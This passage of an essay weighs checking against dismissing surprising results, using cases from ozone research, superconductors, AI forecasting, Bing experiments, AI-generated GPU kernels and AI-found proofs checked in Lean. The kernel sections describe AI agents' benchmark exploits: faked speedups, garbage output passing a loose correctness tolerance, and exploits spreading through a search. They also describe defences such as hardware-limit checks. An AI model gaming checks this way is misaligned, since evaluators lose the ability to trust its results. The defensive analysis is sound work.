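Goddard's scientists first suspected a fault in the satellite, which had outlived its one-year design life, but soon ruled that out. They then looked for ground measurements to compare. The only public ones came from the South Pole, where a trusted station had reported about 300 units, roughly twice the satellite's figure. This was the proper check, but the station's readings were wrong because someone had read the wrong channels on the instrument. The station did not retract them until 1986.

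Farman's account was less favorable to NASA. In a recorded interview that a commenter quotes on RealClimate, he said that NASA had flagged about 70% of one October's readings and that nobody was looking at them. But he also said that NASA knew about the low values by around January 1985. The abstract from December 1984 shows that the team had found them before the British paper appeared, but we have only the team's word that it noticed them within hours.

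Doubt accounts for less than a fifth of the 22 months between the October 1983 measurements and the conference in Prague. For the first eight months, the data went unprocessed because computers were slow and there were no digital links to carry the data. Doubt about the readings took up the next four months, or only two if RealClimate is right that processing began in August. The team then took two months to submit its abstract and waited eight more for the conference.

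A phone call from Wallops to Goddard could have shortened the delay. Halley Bay did not send its data to the international archive that Goddard used, but Shanklin's letter had been at Wallops since the previous autumn. There is no record that anyone there told Goddard about it. If someone had, the team would have known in June 1984 that a second instrument had found unusually low ozone, and could perhaps have announced the result that year.

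There is better evidence that Shigeru Chubachi, a Japanese scientist, was dismissed. He measured very low ozone at Japan's Syowa station in the Antarctic spring of 1982 and presented the results at a conference in Greece in 1984. According to another commenter on RealClimate, people there told him to go back and check his instrument's calibration. That was sensible advice, but comparing his figures with those from other stations would also have helped. Bhartia and McPeters confirm that his work got little notice.

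Spring ozone at Halley Bay had been falling since the mid-1970s, according to the Australian Antarctic Program's *25th anniversary of the discovery of the ozone hole*, but the British group did not publish the decline until 1985.

The delay probably had little effect on policy, and NASA's team and Chubachi lost mainly credit for the discovery. Governments agreed in the 1987 Montreal Protocol to phase out the gases responsible, and planning for this had begun before anyone knew of the hole. RealClimate argues that if Farman had not published, another group would have published soon enough to have a similar effect on the negotiations.

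### The first high-temperature superconductor

Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, of IBM's laboratory near Zurich, were cautious about their discovery. In January 1986 they cooled an oxide of barium, lanthanum and copper and saw its electrical resistance drop suddenly. Within two weeks they had samples in which the drop began at 35 kelvin. The record physicists usually cited had stood since 1973 at 23.3 kelvin, somewhat lower than the figure in AI Impacts' data.

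In *Perovskite-Type Oxides*, their Nobel lecture, Bednorz and Müller (1987) recall that they knew of many earlier reports that nobody could reproduce. In 1983, for example, a researcher at Kagoshima University saw the resistance of a thin film drop suddenly at 180 kelvin, but nobody had repeated the result by the end of 1987, according to Tanaka (1987) in *Research on High-Tc Superconductivity in Japan*. Because of these reports, Bednorz and Müller spent about three months repeating and varying their experiment. They sent their paper to a journal in April under a title that began with "Possible".

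Readers had good reasons to hesitate. Europhysics News' *The Prizes of High T* (1988) notes that the resistance began to fall at around 30 kelvin but reached zero only near 10. The two physicists also could not yet test for the Meissner effect, in which a superconductor expels a magnetic field, because the instrument they needed was not ready until September. That effect is stronger evidence than a fall in resistance, which can have other causes.

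A superconductor group at Iowa State University dismissed the paper's result. Time's *Superconductors!* quotes Douglas Finnemore, a physicist in the group: "We held a meeting and decided there was nothing to it." Shoji Tanaka's group at the University of Tokyo read the same paper in November, started trying to make the material on the 6th, and had a clear magnetic sign of superconductivity a week later.

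Tanaka's group was unusually well prepared, because it had worked on similar oxides for years and already owned a suitable magnetometer. But the material was not hard to make. Physics Today's *Superconductivity seen above the boiling point of nitrogen* describes the original recipe, which was to precipitate a mixture of salts from solution, heat it at 900°C for five hours, press it into pellets and heat it again.

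Bednorz and Müller say that they met sceptical audiences even after their magnetic measurements had shown the Meissner effect. Opinion changed when an independent group in Tokyo found it too. Koichi Kitazawa, a colleague of Tanaka's, reported the group's results at a conference in Boston in early December. Rowell (1991), in *High-Temperature Superconductivity*, thinks many in the field remember that moment best. Paul Chu of the University of Houston showed supporting data at the same conference. Garisto (2023), in *April 1986*, found that the original paper had no citations in 1986 and more than 1,000 in 1987.

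Other physicists' disbelief therefore accounts for at most about two months of delay, from publication in September to the start of the Tokyo experiment. Garisto gives the publication date as June, which would make the gap five months, but Physics Today and Time both support September. Part of the delay was also the time it took physicists to come across the paper. The discoverers' own caution and the journal's schedule together accounted for eight months.

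Two months mattered because the record was about to rise fast. By the end of December, three laboratories had reached about 40 kelvin with related materials, and in late January a group at the University of Alabama in Huntsville, working with Chu's group, made the yttrium compound that reached 92 kelvin. The Iowa State group may have lost a head start, but it probably did not stay behind for long. By March 1987, physicists from Ames, where the university is, were reporting superconductors above 90 kelvin.

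Researchers at Bell Communications Research, an American telephone laboratory, may have lost more by delaying a measurement. On 3 January 1987 they made five samples containing yttrium and barium in different proportions. X-rays showed that the samples were mixtures of several compounds, and earlier magnetic measurements had suggested that an oxide of yttrium was very likely not superconducting. The researchers did not measure the samples' resistance until 25 February, when news of a similar material came from China. Two of the five were superconducting at 91 kelvin. The laboratory had made them 26 days before the Alabama group made its compound, and measuring their resistance promptly could have given it priority for one of the largest jumps in AI Impacts' survey.

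Japan also came close to cutting its support. In early November 1986, an outside committee advised the government to end the national programme that included Tanaka's research when its three years ran out in March. Tanaka's group confirmed the discovery soon afterwards, and the ministry extended the programme by a year.

The public lost very little from the delay. Garisto writes that the new materials proved unsuitable for commercial use and are still mostly of interest to scientists. The main losses were credit and a few months of research.

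### The MATH forecasts

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) introduced MATH, a benchmark of 12,500 problems from mathematics competitions, in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, and found that even enormous language models did badly on it. They concluded that, if the trends continued, making models larger would not be a practical way to achieve strong mathematical reasoning, and that researchers would probably need new algorithms. At least one person told them the benchmark was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do.

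Jacob Steinhardt of the University of California, Berkeley, who had helped to create the MATH benchmark, paid for forecasts of future scores in August 2021, when the record was 6.9%. Steinhardt (2022) reports in *AI forecasting one year in* that the forecasters expected 12.7% by 30 June 2022 and just over 50% by mid-2025. On 30 June 2022, Google published a score of 50.3% by its model Minerva, a level the forecasters had expected three years later.

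Minerva's score depended partly on how Google's researchers used the model. It solved 33.6% of the problems when it gave one answer to each, according to *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022). To reach 50.3%, the researchers had it attempt each problem 64 times and took the most common answer. This works because a problem can have many wrong answers but usually has few right ones, so correct attempts tend to agree. Even the smallest version of Minerva, without this technique, scored 14.1%, which would also have beaten the forecast.

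The forecasters had given almost no chance to a score as high as 50.3%. The website they used limited how wide a range they could enter, which may partly explain this. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good record. That forecast had no such limit, and it gave only about a one in four chance of a score above 50.3% even by 2026. Steinhardt himself had thought the original forecasts were too optimistic, and he suspects that most AI researchers would have guessed lower still.

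The timing makes the error look worse than it was. If Google had published a day later, the record on the deadline would still have been about 7%, and a forecast of 12.7% would have seemed too high. The forecasters also overestimated progress on one of the other three benchmarks in the contest. Their more serious mistake was being too confident about a new benchmark that few people had tried hard to beat.

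A little research could have made the forecasters less confident. A commenter on Steinhardt's post noted that the best score on LAMBADA, an earlier language benchmark, had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year. Collecting such histories for a few dozen benchmarks might take several days. But the commenter admitted thinking of this only afterwards, and we can't tell from one example what the full set would have suggested.

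The harm from the error is hard to assess. Anyone who relied on the forecasts had less time to prepare for models that could do mathematics, but nobody seems to have documented a decision that turned out badly as a result. Low expectations can also discourage people from working on a problem, as they did with neural networks before AlexNet, though they evidently didn't discourage Google's researchers in this case.

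Some forecasters learned from the surprise. The record reached 69.6% by mid-2023, close to the middle of the range Steinhardt had predicted after seeing Minerva's score. Others were slower to adjust. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) describes a tournament that began around the time of Minerva's release. Its generalist forecasters, chosen for their strong track records, at first gave only a 5% chance that the score would pass 55% by 2024, but it did so a year early.

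### When belief was the costly mistake

Cold fusion is the best-known case of believing a claimed jump too soon. In March 1989, Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced at the University of Utah that they had produced nuclear fusion at room temperature in a tabletop apparatus. Within weeks, the state of Utah set aside $5 million for the research. Most laboratories that tried to reproduce the effect found nothing, and the state-funded institute closed in 1991.

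Only part of the waste came from believing the result too early. Utah committed its money before anyone had solidly confirmed the result, but the physicists and chemists who spent that spring trying to reproduce it were checking it, much as Tanaka's group had done in 1986. Their work looks wasted only because the result turned out to be wrong. Many of them repeated the same check at the same time, though, which a little coordination could have avoided.

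Superconductor research also produced false results after 1986. In *A Case Study of a Scientific Error* (2020), the French physicist Pascal Lederer describes a paper he published with a team of experimenters in 1988, which reported what seemed to be a crucial result about a revolutionary theory. Its conclusions were wrong, but other researchers corrected them within a few months, so the mistake did less harm than cold fusion. Lederer blames psychological and social pressures as well as the science and the instruments.

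Kohavi (2012) describes a close counterpart to the headline experiment, a Bing bug that gave some users very poor search results. The number of distinct queries per user rose by more than 10%, and revenue rose too. Bing used both measures to judge its progress. People were presumably searching again because their first search had failed, so a manager who took the increases as progress would have deliberately made the search engine worse.

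The bug and the longer headlines both raised revenue by a surprising amount, and it took an investigation to tell them apart. Kohavi and colleagues report that each of the puzzling results they studied took several people weeks or months to explain, so checking a surprising result can take much longer than the few days the headline test took.

### Which dismissals people remember

Stories of vindication make doubt seem wrong more often than it is. Suppose researchers dismiss 1,000 startling claims, of which 20 are real, and later work revives ten of them. Those ten become good stories, while the 980 false claims are mostly forgotten. Someone who knows only the stories will think dismissals are usually mistakes, although 98% of them were right. They will also miss half of the real losses, the ten claims that nobody revived.

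Tanaka's history mentions some claims that have nearly disappeared in this way. In 1986, the researcher at Kagoshima reported an odd change in the resistance of a second material at around 40 kelvin, but his temperature measurement later turned out to be inaccurate. Nobody found such an explanation for his earlier result at 180 kelvin, or for a similar one from Nihon University. Both were probably errors too, but the record would look the same if one of them had been real and very hard to reproduce.

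When a real discovery about nature is dismissed, there is a good chance that someone will make it again. British, Japanese and American groups were all measuring Antarctic ozone in the early 1980s, so no single dismissal could have hidden the hole for long. But other groups can't be counted on to test an idea in one company's backlog. If the developer at Bing had worked on something else that week, Microsoft might never have known what it was missing. Losses from ideas dismissed inside a company are therefore likely to be the most undercounted.

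Retelling also embellishes the stories that survive, which makes doubters seem more careless than they were. The legend about NASA is simpler than the real history and has a clearer moral, because it leaves out the months the team spent trying to confirm its readings.

The cases of dismissal here have the same bias, so they can show the consequences of a wrong dismissal, but not how often dismissals are wrong.

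### Doubt or failure to check?

| Case | Who discounted it | Time lost | What a check required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing's headlines | Program managers | More than 6 months | A few days of one engineer's work |
| Ozone hole | NASA's own team, while it checked | 2 to 4 months | Correct readings from one ground station |
| 35-kelvin superconductor | Iowa State and others | Up to about 2 months | About a week in a well-prepared laboratory |
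| Yttrium samples | The laboratory that made them | 7 weeks | One measurement of resistance |
| MATH | Forecasters | None, but the score came 3 years before they expected it | Perhaps several days of research |

About ten of the twelve to fourteen months in the table are due to a failure to check, and so is the only loss that anyone can put in dollars. The total is very rough, because it adds months at a search engine to months in a laboratory and counts the whole interval before the Tokyo experiment as a failure to check.

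The ozone case is the exception, because NASA's team did check and still lost time. Its mistake, if it made one, was to rely on a single station. The satellite and the South Pole instrument disagreed by a factor of two, so one of them was wrong, but the team couldn't tell which from those two readings alone. The British had a third measurement that would have helped to settle the question.

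## When is a surprising result worth checking, and when is it right to discard it?

A surprising result is worth checking if its chance of being real, multiplied by its value if real, is greater than the value of the time and money needed to check it. It is right to discard a claim that is too improbable for what it is worth, or one that breaks a physical limit. The chance of being real hardly matters for some mathematical proofs, because a computer can now settle in hours whether they are correct, but it matters much more where checks are slow or miss many faults.

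### Three responses compared

Someone who meets a surprising result can discard it, accept it or check it. Let p be the chance that it is real, B its value if it is, L the loss from accepting it if it is false, and c the cost of a check that is never wrong. The average payoffs are:

discard = 0

accept = p × B − (1 − p) × L

check = p × B − c

Accepting a result gains B if it is real and loses L if it isn't. Checking it first also gains B if it is real and avoids the loss if it isn't, but subtracts c either way.

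Suppose p is 10%, B is 100, L is 20 and c is 1, with the last three all in the same unit, such as thousands of dollars. Accepting the result has an expected value of 10 − 18 = −8, and checking it has an expected value of 10 − 1 = 9. Discarding the result is therefore better than accepting it unchecked, but checking it is better than either.

Checking is better than discarding when p is greater than c ÷ B, which is 1% here. It is better than accepting the result unchecked when (1 − p) × L is greater than c, which here means p is below 95%. We rarely know p well, but in this example checking is the best choice for any estimate between 1% and 95%.

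Real checks make mistakes. If a check passes 90% of real results and 5% of false ones, its payoff is:

imperfect check = 0.9 × p × B − 0.05 × (1 − p) × L − c

With the same numbers this is 9 − 0.9 − 1 = 7.1, so the mistakes cost about a fifth of the benefit.

| Chance the result is real | Discard | Accept | Perfect check | Imperfect check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 | −19.9 | −0.9 | −1.9 |
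| 10% | 0 | −8 | 9 | 7.1 |
| 50% | 0 | 40 | 49 | 43.5 |
| 99% | 0 | 98.8 | 98 | 88.1 |

If a surprising result has a one in a thousand chance of being real, it is right to discard it. Even a perfect check would cost 1 and bring in 0.1 on average. The imperfect check is worse, because fewer than 2% of the results that passed it would be real, and accepting a result is worthwhile only if its chance of being real is above about 17%.

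A small chance of being real isn't enough reason to discard a result, though. If the same one-in-a-thousand result were worth 10,000 instead of 100, a perfect check would again give 9.

An idea can be worth testing even when it is very unlikely to work, as with the longer ad headlines that Bing left untested for six months. If a test takes an engineer three days and costs about $6,000, a possible gain of $100 million a year justifies it at any chance above about one in 17,000. Roughly one Bing experiment in 30,000 produced a gain of that size, so one year's revenue from those gains would not have covered the cost of testing every idea, but two years' revenue would have, even without counting smaller successes.

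B should include only what we would lose by discarding the result. For the Antarctic ozone hole, that was some months of warning, because other groups were also measuring it. For Bing's headlines, it was the whole gain.

### When a program produces the candidates

In an automated search, a program generates thousands of candidates and keeps those that score best, which favors candidates that exploit flaws in the scoring. Suppose a program writes 10,000 kernels for graphics chips. The legitimate ones are at most five times faster than standard software, but 20 contain an exploit that makes them look 100 times faster. Those 20 take the top 20 places, though they are only 0.2% of the kernels. If the program also uses its best kernels as examples for the next round, as Sakana AI's did, the exploits will spread.

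One simple filter is to discard any candidate that beats the record by more than a set factor, such as ten. This takes almost no effort and removes the most extreme exploits. But it also discards every real jump above that limit, and would have excluded nuclear weapons if applied to explosives. Smaller exploits still get through, such as one that makes a kernel look nine times faster.

It is hard to choose a good cap. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* describes false speedups of more than 1,000 times, but its results also include speedups of 280 times on the shortest inputs and 125 to 148 times on slightly longer ones. A cap of 100 would have discarded those results along with the exploits, and nobody could have known beforehand that a cap of 500 would keep them.

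A large speedup may also just mean that the old program was slow. In *SOL-ExecBench*, a benchmark from the chip company Nvidia, a kernel's speedup over standard code had almost no correlation with how close it came to the minimum time the hardware allows. A kernel can run ten times faster than the standard code and still take more than ten times that minimum.

### Limits set by the hardware

A limit based on physics avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the record. No honest kernel can finish before the chip has had time both to do the calculations and to move the data:

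shortest possible time = the larger of (calculations needed ÷ calculations per second) and (data to move ÷ data per second)

Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab gives an example for KernelBench, its kernel benchmark. Multiplying two tables of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers takes about 137 billion calculations. An Nvidia H100 chip can do at most about 990 trillion a second at the precision used, so the arithmetic takes at least 0.138 milliseconds. Moving the data takes at least 0.029 milliseconds. The larger figure is the limit, and a kernel that finishes sooner has not done the full multiplication. Most well-written kernels are slower than the limit, so the laboratory advises a closer look even at one that only matches it.

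Wafer's *Case Study* (2026) shows why such a limit is useful even when a benchmark already has other checks. Wafer, a startup that uses AI agents to write kernels, got one that appeared to be 104 times faster than the standard code. The kernel requested 256 bytes more memory than the chip could provide, but the software ran it anyway, so it read and wrote memory it had never set up and returned garbage after 0.02 milliseconds. The garbage passed the correctness check because the right answers were around 0.00006 and the check allowed errors of up to 0.001. A kernel that returned only zeros would also have met that tolerance.

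Wafer's staff noticed the kernel because its speed looked wrong, and they calculated that the chip could not do the arithmetic that fast. They reran their existing checks, and the kernel passed again. A new check ran the kernel several times on the same input and exposed the fault, because the answers differed.

SOL-ExecBench builds the hardware limit into its scores. A kernel that matches an already optimised baseline scores 0.5, and one that reaches the limit scores 1:

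score = (baseline time − limit) ÷ [(kernel time − limit) + (baseline time − limit)]

If the hardware limit is 50 milliseconds and the baseline takes 100, a kernel that takes 75 scores 50 ÷ 75, or 0.67. A developer can't earn a huge score by beating slow code, because a kernel that runs at the hardware limit scores 1, the maximum.

The calculated limit can be wrong. Nvidia's tool uses the size of the tables but not the numbers in them, so it can miss legitimate shortcuts. If a table is mostly zeros, a legitimate kernel can skip most of the work and might finish in less than the calculated minimum time. SOL-ExecBench therefore treats a time below this minimum as an "audit signal", and its developers review both the kernel and the limit. Checking against the limit also won't detect exploits that stay within it, such as one that makes a slow kernel look twice as fast.

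Like *SOL-ExecBench*, *CANN Bench* (2026) scores kernels against hardware limits, in its case on Ascend chips. Its rules include protections against exploits. For example, the timing must stay under the evaluator's control.

### Setting results aside for review

The people running a search can keep a suspicious result out of the ranking and out of the next round of the search until someone has examined it, rather than accepting or deleting it right away. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), a list ranked by language models, does something similar for mathematics. In its October edition, 11 problems were labeled "disputed claim" and six had a claimed solution under review, and all of them kept their places on the list.

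Setting a surprising result aside only works if someone eventually checks it. SOL-ExecBench's automatic checks rejected 589 kernels, and at half an hour each, reviewing them all would take one person more than seven weeks of full-time work. SOL-ExecBench therefore reserves human review for kernels that would become a new baseline. This is sensible because a false baseline would distort every later score on that problem, while a false result in the middle of the ranking does little damage.

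When reviewers are scarce, even a crude filter can help. Suppose a search produces 1,000 suspicious results, of which 20 are real, and reviewers have time for 100. If they choose at random, they will find two real ones on average. If a free automatic test first removes 800 of the 980 false results and none of the real ones, they will find ten on average. Even if the test also removes half of the real results, they will find about five, which is still more than the two they would find without it.

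If they had time to review all 1,000, however, the same faulty test would make them miss ten real results and save them only time. A filter that discards real jumps is therefore easier to defend when reviewers are overwhelmed, and its owner should loosen it as reviewing takes less work.

### Detectors that flag honest work

A detector's warnings are right more often when exploits are common. Suppose a detector catches 90% of exploits and wrongly flags 2% of honest kernels. If 14.5% of kernels are exploits, the share that SOL-ExecBench rejected, about 88% of the flagged kernels will be exploits. If only 0.9% of kernels are exploits, as in the audit of kernels that had already passed KernelBench-Verified's tests, about 29% of the flagged kernels will be. In the second case, anyone who discards every flagged kernel will mostly be discarding honest work, even though the detector's error rates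 are the same.

One such case comes from a contest run by METR, in which people try to write a fast kernel and Anthropic's model Claude judges whether they have cheated. In *When the AI Safety Net Catches the Wrong Fish*, Aaron Johnson describes changing an ordinary setting in his code. The kernel gave correct answers, and Claude wrote in its review that the kernel was legitimate and that it had found no evidence of cheating. The system still marked the kernel as an exploit and barred it from the leaderboard. The kernel was also slightly slower than his earlier version, processing about 423,000 numbers a second.

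This is one contestant's account of his own work, so it shows that such errors happen but not how often. Johnson points out that they can also lead honest programmers to avoid legitimate techniques that might set off the detector. Fixed rules have a similar effect. SOL-ExecBench forbids kernels from running several streams of work at once because some exploits use them to hide work, and its developers acknowledge that this also rules out some honest methods.

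An unusual method is more likely than a familiar one to look like an exploit, so real jumps may be flagged more often than ordinary honest kernels. These mistakes are much easier to correct when the detector gives its reasons. In Johnson's case, the written review contradicted the verdict, and anyone comparing them could have seen within minutes that something was wrong.

### Mathematics, where a check can settle the matter

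In October 2025 the OpenAI mathematician Mark Sellke posted that the company's GPT-5 language model had found solutions to ten problems "listed as open" on a website of questions posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, then wrote that the model had solved ten "previously unsolved" problems that had been open for decades. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, Thomas Bloom, who runs the website, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved the problems. The Decoder explains that "open" on the site meant only that Bloom did not know of a solution.

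The solutions were correct but not new. Anyone could easily have checked this by reading the papers or asking Bloom. There was also reason to suspect it beforehand. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 problems on the list changed from open to solved in 2024 and the first eight months of 2025, and that some of those had been solved years earlier.

The next major claim was much bigger, and it was true. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A carefully chosen square grid gives slightly more than n pairs. He conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, meaning that for any fixed ε above zero, the number of pairs would stay below n^(1+ε) once n was large enough. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this by constructing ever larger sets of points with at least n^(1+ε) pairs, for one fixed ε above zero.

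Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) confirmed the result and published a shorter proof in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*. In their version, ε is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. This is such a tiny gain over the old record that no filter based on size would have flagged it. It mattered because the conjecture ruled out any fixed gain, however small.

Someone judging the claim only by its plausibility might well have dismissed it. Most experts believed the conjecture, and Jacob Tsimerman, one of the nine mathematicians who wrote the *Remarks*, had briefly looked for a counterexample and failed. But Daniel Litt, whom OpenAI asked to check the argument because he knew the relevant number theory, writes that he did not need long to convince himself that it was correct. Victor Wang thinks the check went smoothly partly because the argument fits in a few pages, and that people might have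 been less willing to examine a longer one.

Not all of the nine checked every step. Timothy Gowers says he lacked the background for a detailed assessment. But a computer has since checked the argument. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a 14,831-line version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies each step of a proof. The Lean version assumes two older theorems, and the researchers compared both with their published sources by hand.

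Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the nine, warns that the success does not show how often earlier proofs claimed for AI were wrong. She expects that it will often be easier for AI to produce a convincing proof than a correct one. If she is right, a persuasive argument should raise p only a little, and readers will have to rely more on checks.

### What Lean checks and what it leaves open

By October 2026, the number of claims made checking them difficult. OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 open problems and released 722 papers on 372 of them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% came with a complete Lean proof, while *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (Hindustan Times, 2026) counts 127 problems, or 34%. Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three papers and repaired 14 others. According to *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi,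 2026), none of the three withdrawn papers had a Lean proof. Three in 722 is a very low rate, but it can only rise as people read more of the papers, many of which are over 100 pages long.

The papers also depend on one another. Leech and colleagues note that a result on whether an algorithm can tell which equations have solutions in fractions relies on two other new papers in the release. If each of the three independently had a 95% chance of being correct, the final result would have about an 86% chance of being correct. Reviewers with little time are better off starting with the papers that others build on.

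Checking proofs by hand takes many experts. Carolyn Johnson reports in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* that 30 mathematicians met at Harvard to grade four AI systems' answers to ten problems. At the same ratio of graders to problems, OpenAI's 372 problems would need about 1,100 mathematicians.

A Lean proof moves most of this work to a computer. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with Claude. Singal (2026), in *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman Who “Debunked” The Claude-Alpöge Riemann*, writes that the computer check took hours, and that the organisations behind Lean and its main library declared "full confidence" in the proof a day later. The proof stood, although a physics student had claimed on the first day to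 have found a fatal flaw and kept insisting on it, and many people shared her claims.

An independent mathematician, Alessandro Masullo, released his own attempt to prove the Riemann hypothesis on the same day. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, thezvi describes it as a 940-page manuscript that Masullo considers far from ready. Experts may need months to check 940 pages of ordinary mathematics, even though they could determine whether 17 million lines were correct in a day.

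A proof that passes Lean can still prove the wrong statement or repeat a known result. James Maynard of Oxford was already "98 or 99 percent certain" of Alpöge's proof before the Lean check was finished, according to Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, but he warned that people must make sure Lean is proving the statement they care about. Checking the statement can be quick. For an earlier OpenAI result on the Riemann hypothesis, Leech and colleagues note that the formal statement is nine lines long and uses the library's standard definition. Lean also doesn't check whether a result is new. It would have passed correct proofs of all ten Erdős problems in 2025, because the mistake was about who had solved them first.

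In early December, djbinder wrote in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026) that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, had solved dozens of open problems in the previous few months. Only a few years earlier, people had mocked such models for being unable to multiply numbers consistently.

Someone who learned from the Erdős episode to dismiss claims of AI proofs would therefore have been wrong about many of the most important results in mathematics a year later, because the share of such claims that were correct had risen faster than most people could change their opinions. People who checked the proofs could judge them without knowing that share.

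### When checks are slow or partial

Few other fields have anything like Lean, which checks mathematical proofs by computer. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* points out that physics ultimately depends on experiments to decide between theories that are equally possible on paper. A drug trial can take years, and a new benchmark may have the same flaw as the old one.

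A weak check can be worse than discarding the result unchecked. Take the original example, with a 10% chance that the result is real, and suppose the check passes 90% of real results but also half of the false ones. Its payoff is 9 − 9 − 1 = −1, so discarding is better. Adding a second check of the same quality raises the payoff to about 2 if it detects different faults. This assumes that each check subtracts 1 from the payoff when it is run, and that the second is run only on results that pass the first. If both checks miss the same faults, the second only lowers the payoff. This is why running the old checks again on Wafer's kernel was useless.

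Quick checks should usually come first. Suppose a result has a 0.5% chance of being real and would be worth 100 units of effort if it were. A perfect check that takes 1 unit is not worth running, because the average gain is only 0.5. But if a quick check takes 0.1 units, never rejects a real result and eliminates 80% of the false ones, only about one result in five needs the full check. The average effort falls to 0.3 units, which is less than the average gain, so the claim becomes worth pursuing. Examples of quick checks are comparing a kernel's running time with the hardware limit and seeing whether a gain on one benchmark also appears on another.

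Delay can make accepting a result better than checking it. Suppose a perfect check takes so long that the result loses half its value in the meantime. In the original example, checking is still the best choice when p is 10%, with a payoff of 4. But accepting immediately becomes better once p passes 27%, instead of 95% with an instant check. If the loss from a false result were 1,000 instead of 20, as it might be for a harmful drug, accepting would not be better than waiting for the slow check until p passed about 95%.

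People can sometimes avoid this choice by acting on a small scale while the check continues. A company could use a surprisingly fast kernel in one product and keep the old code as a backup, which lowers L while keeping some of B.

Evaluators can also arrange a good check before anyone makes a claim. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* includes a set of unsolved problems chosen so that a program can test any proposed solution. CASP's assessors did much the same in biology when they gave entrants a protein whose structure nobody had managed to solve. This works only for questions whose answers are easy to test, and many important abilities, such as giving good advice or choosing which experiment to run, are hard to test.
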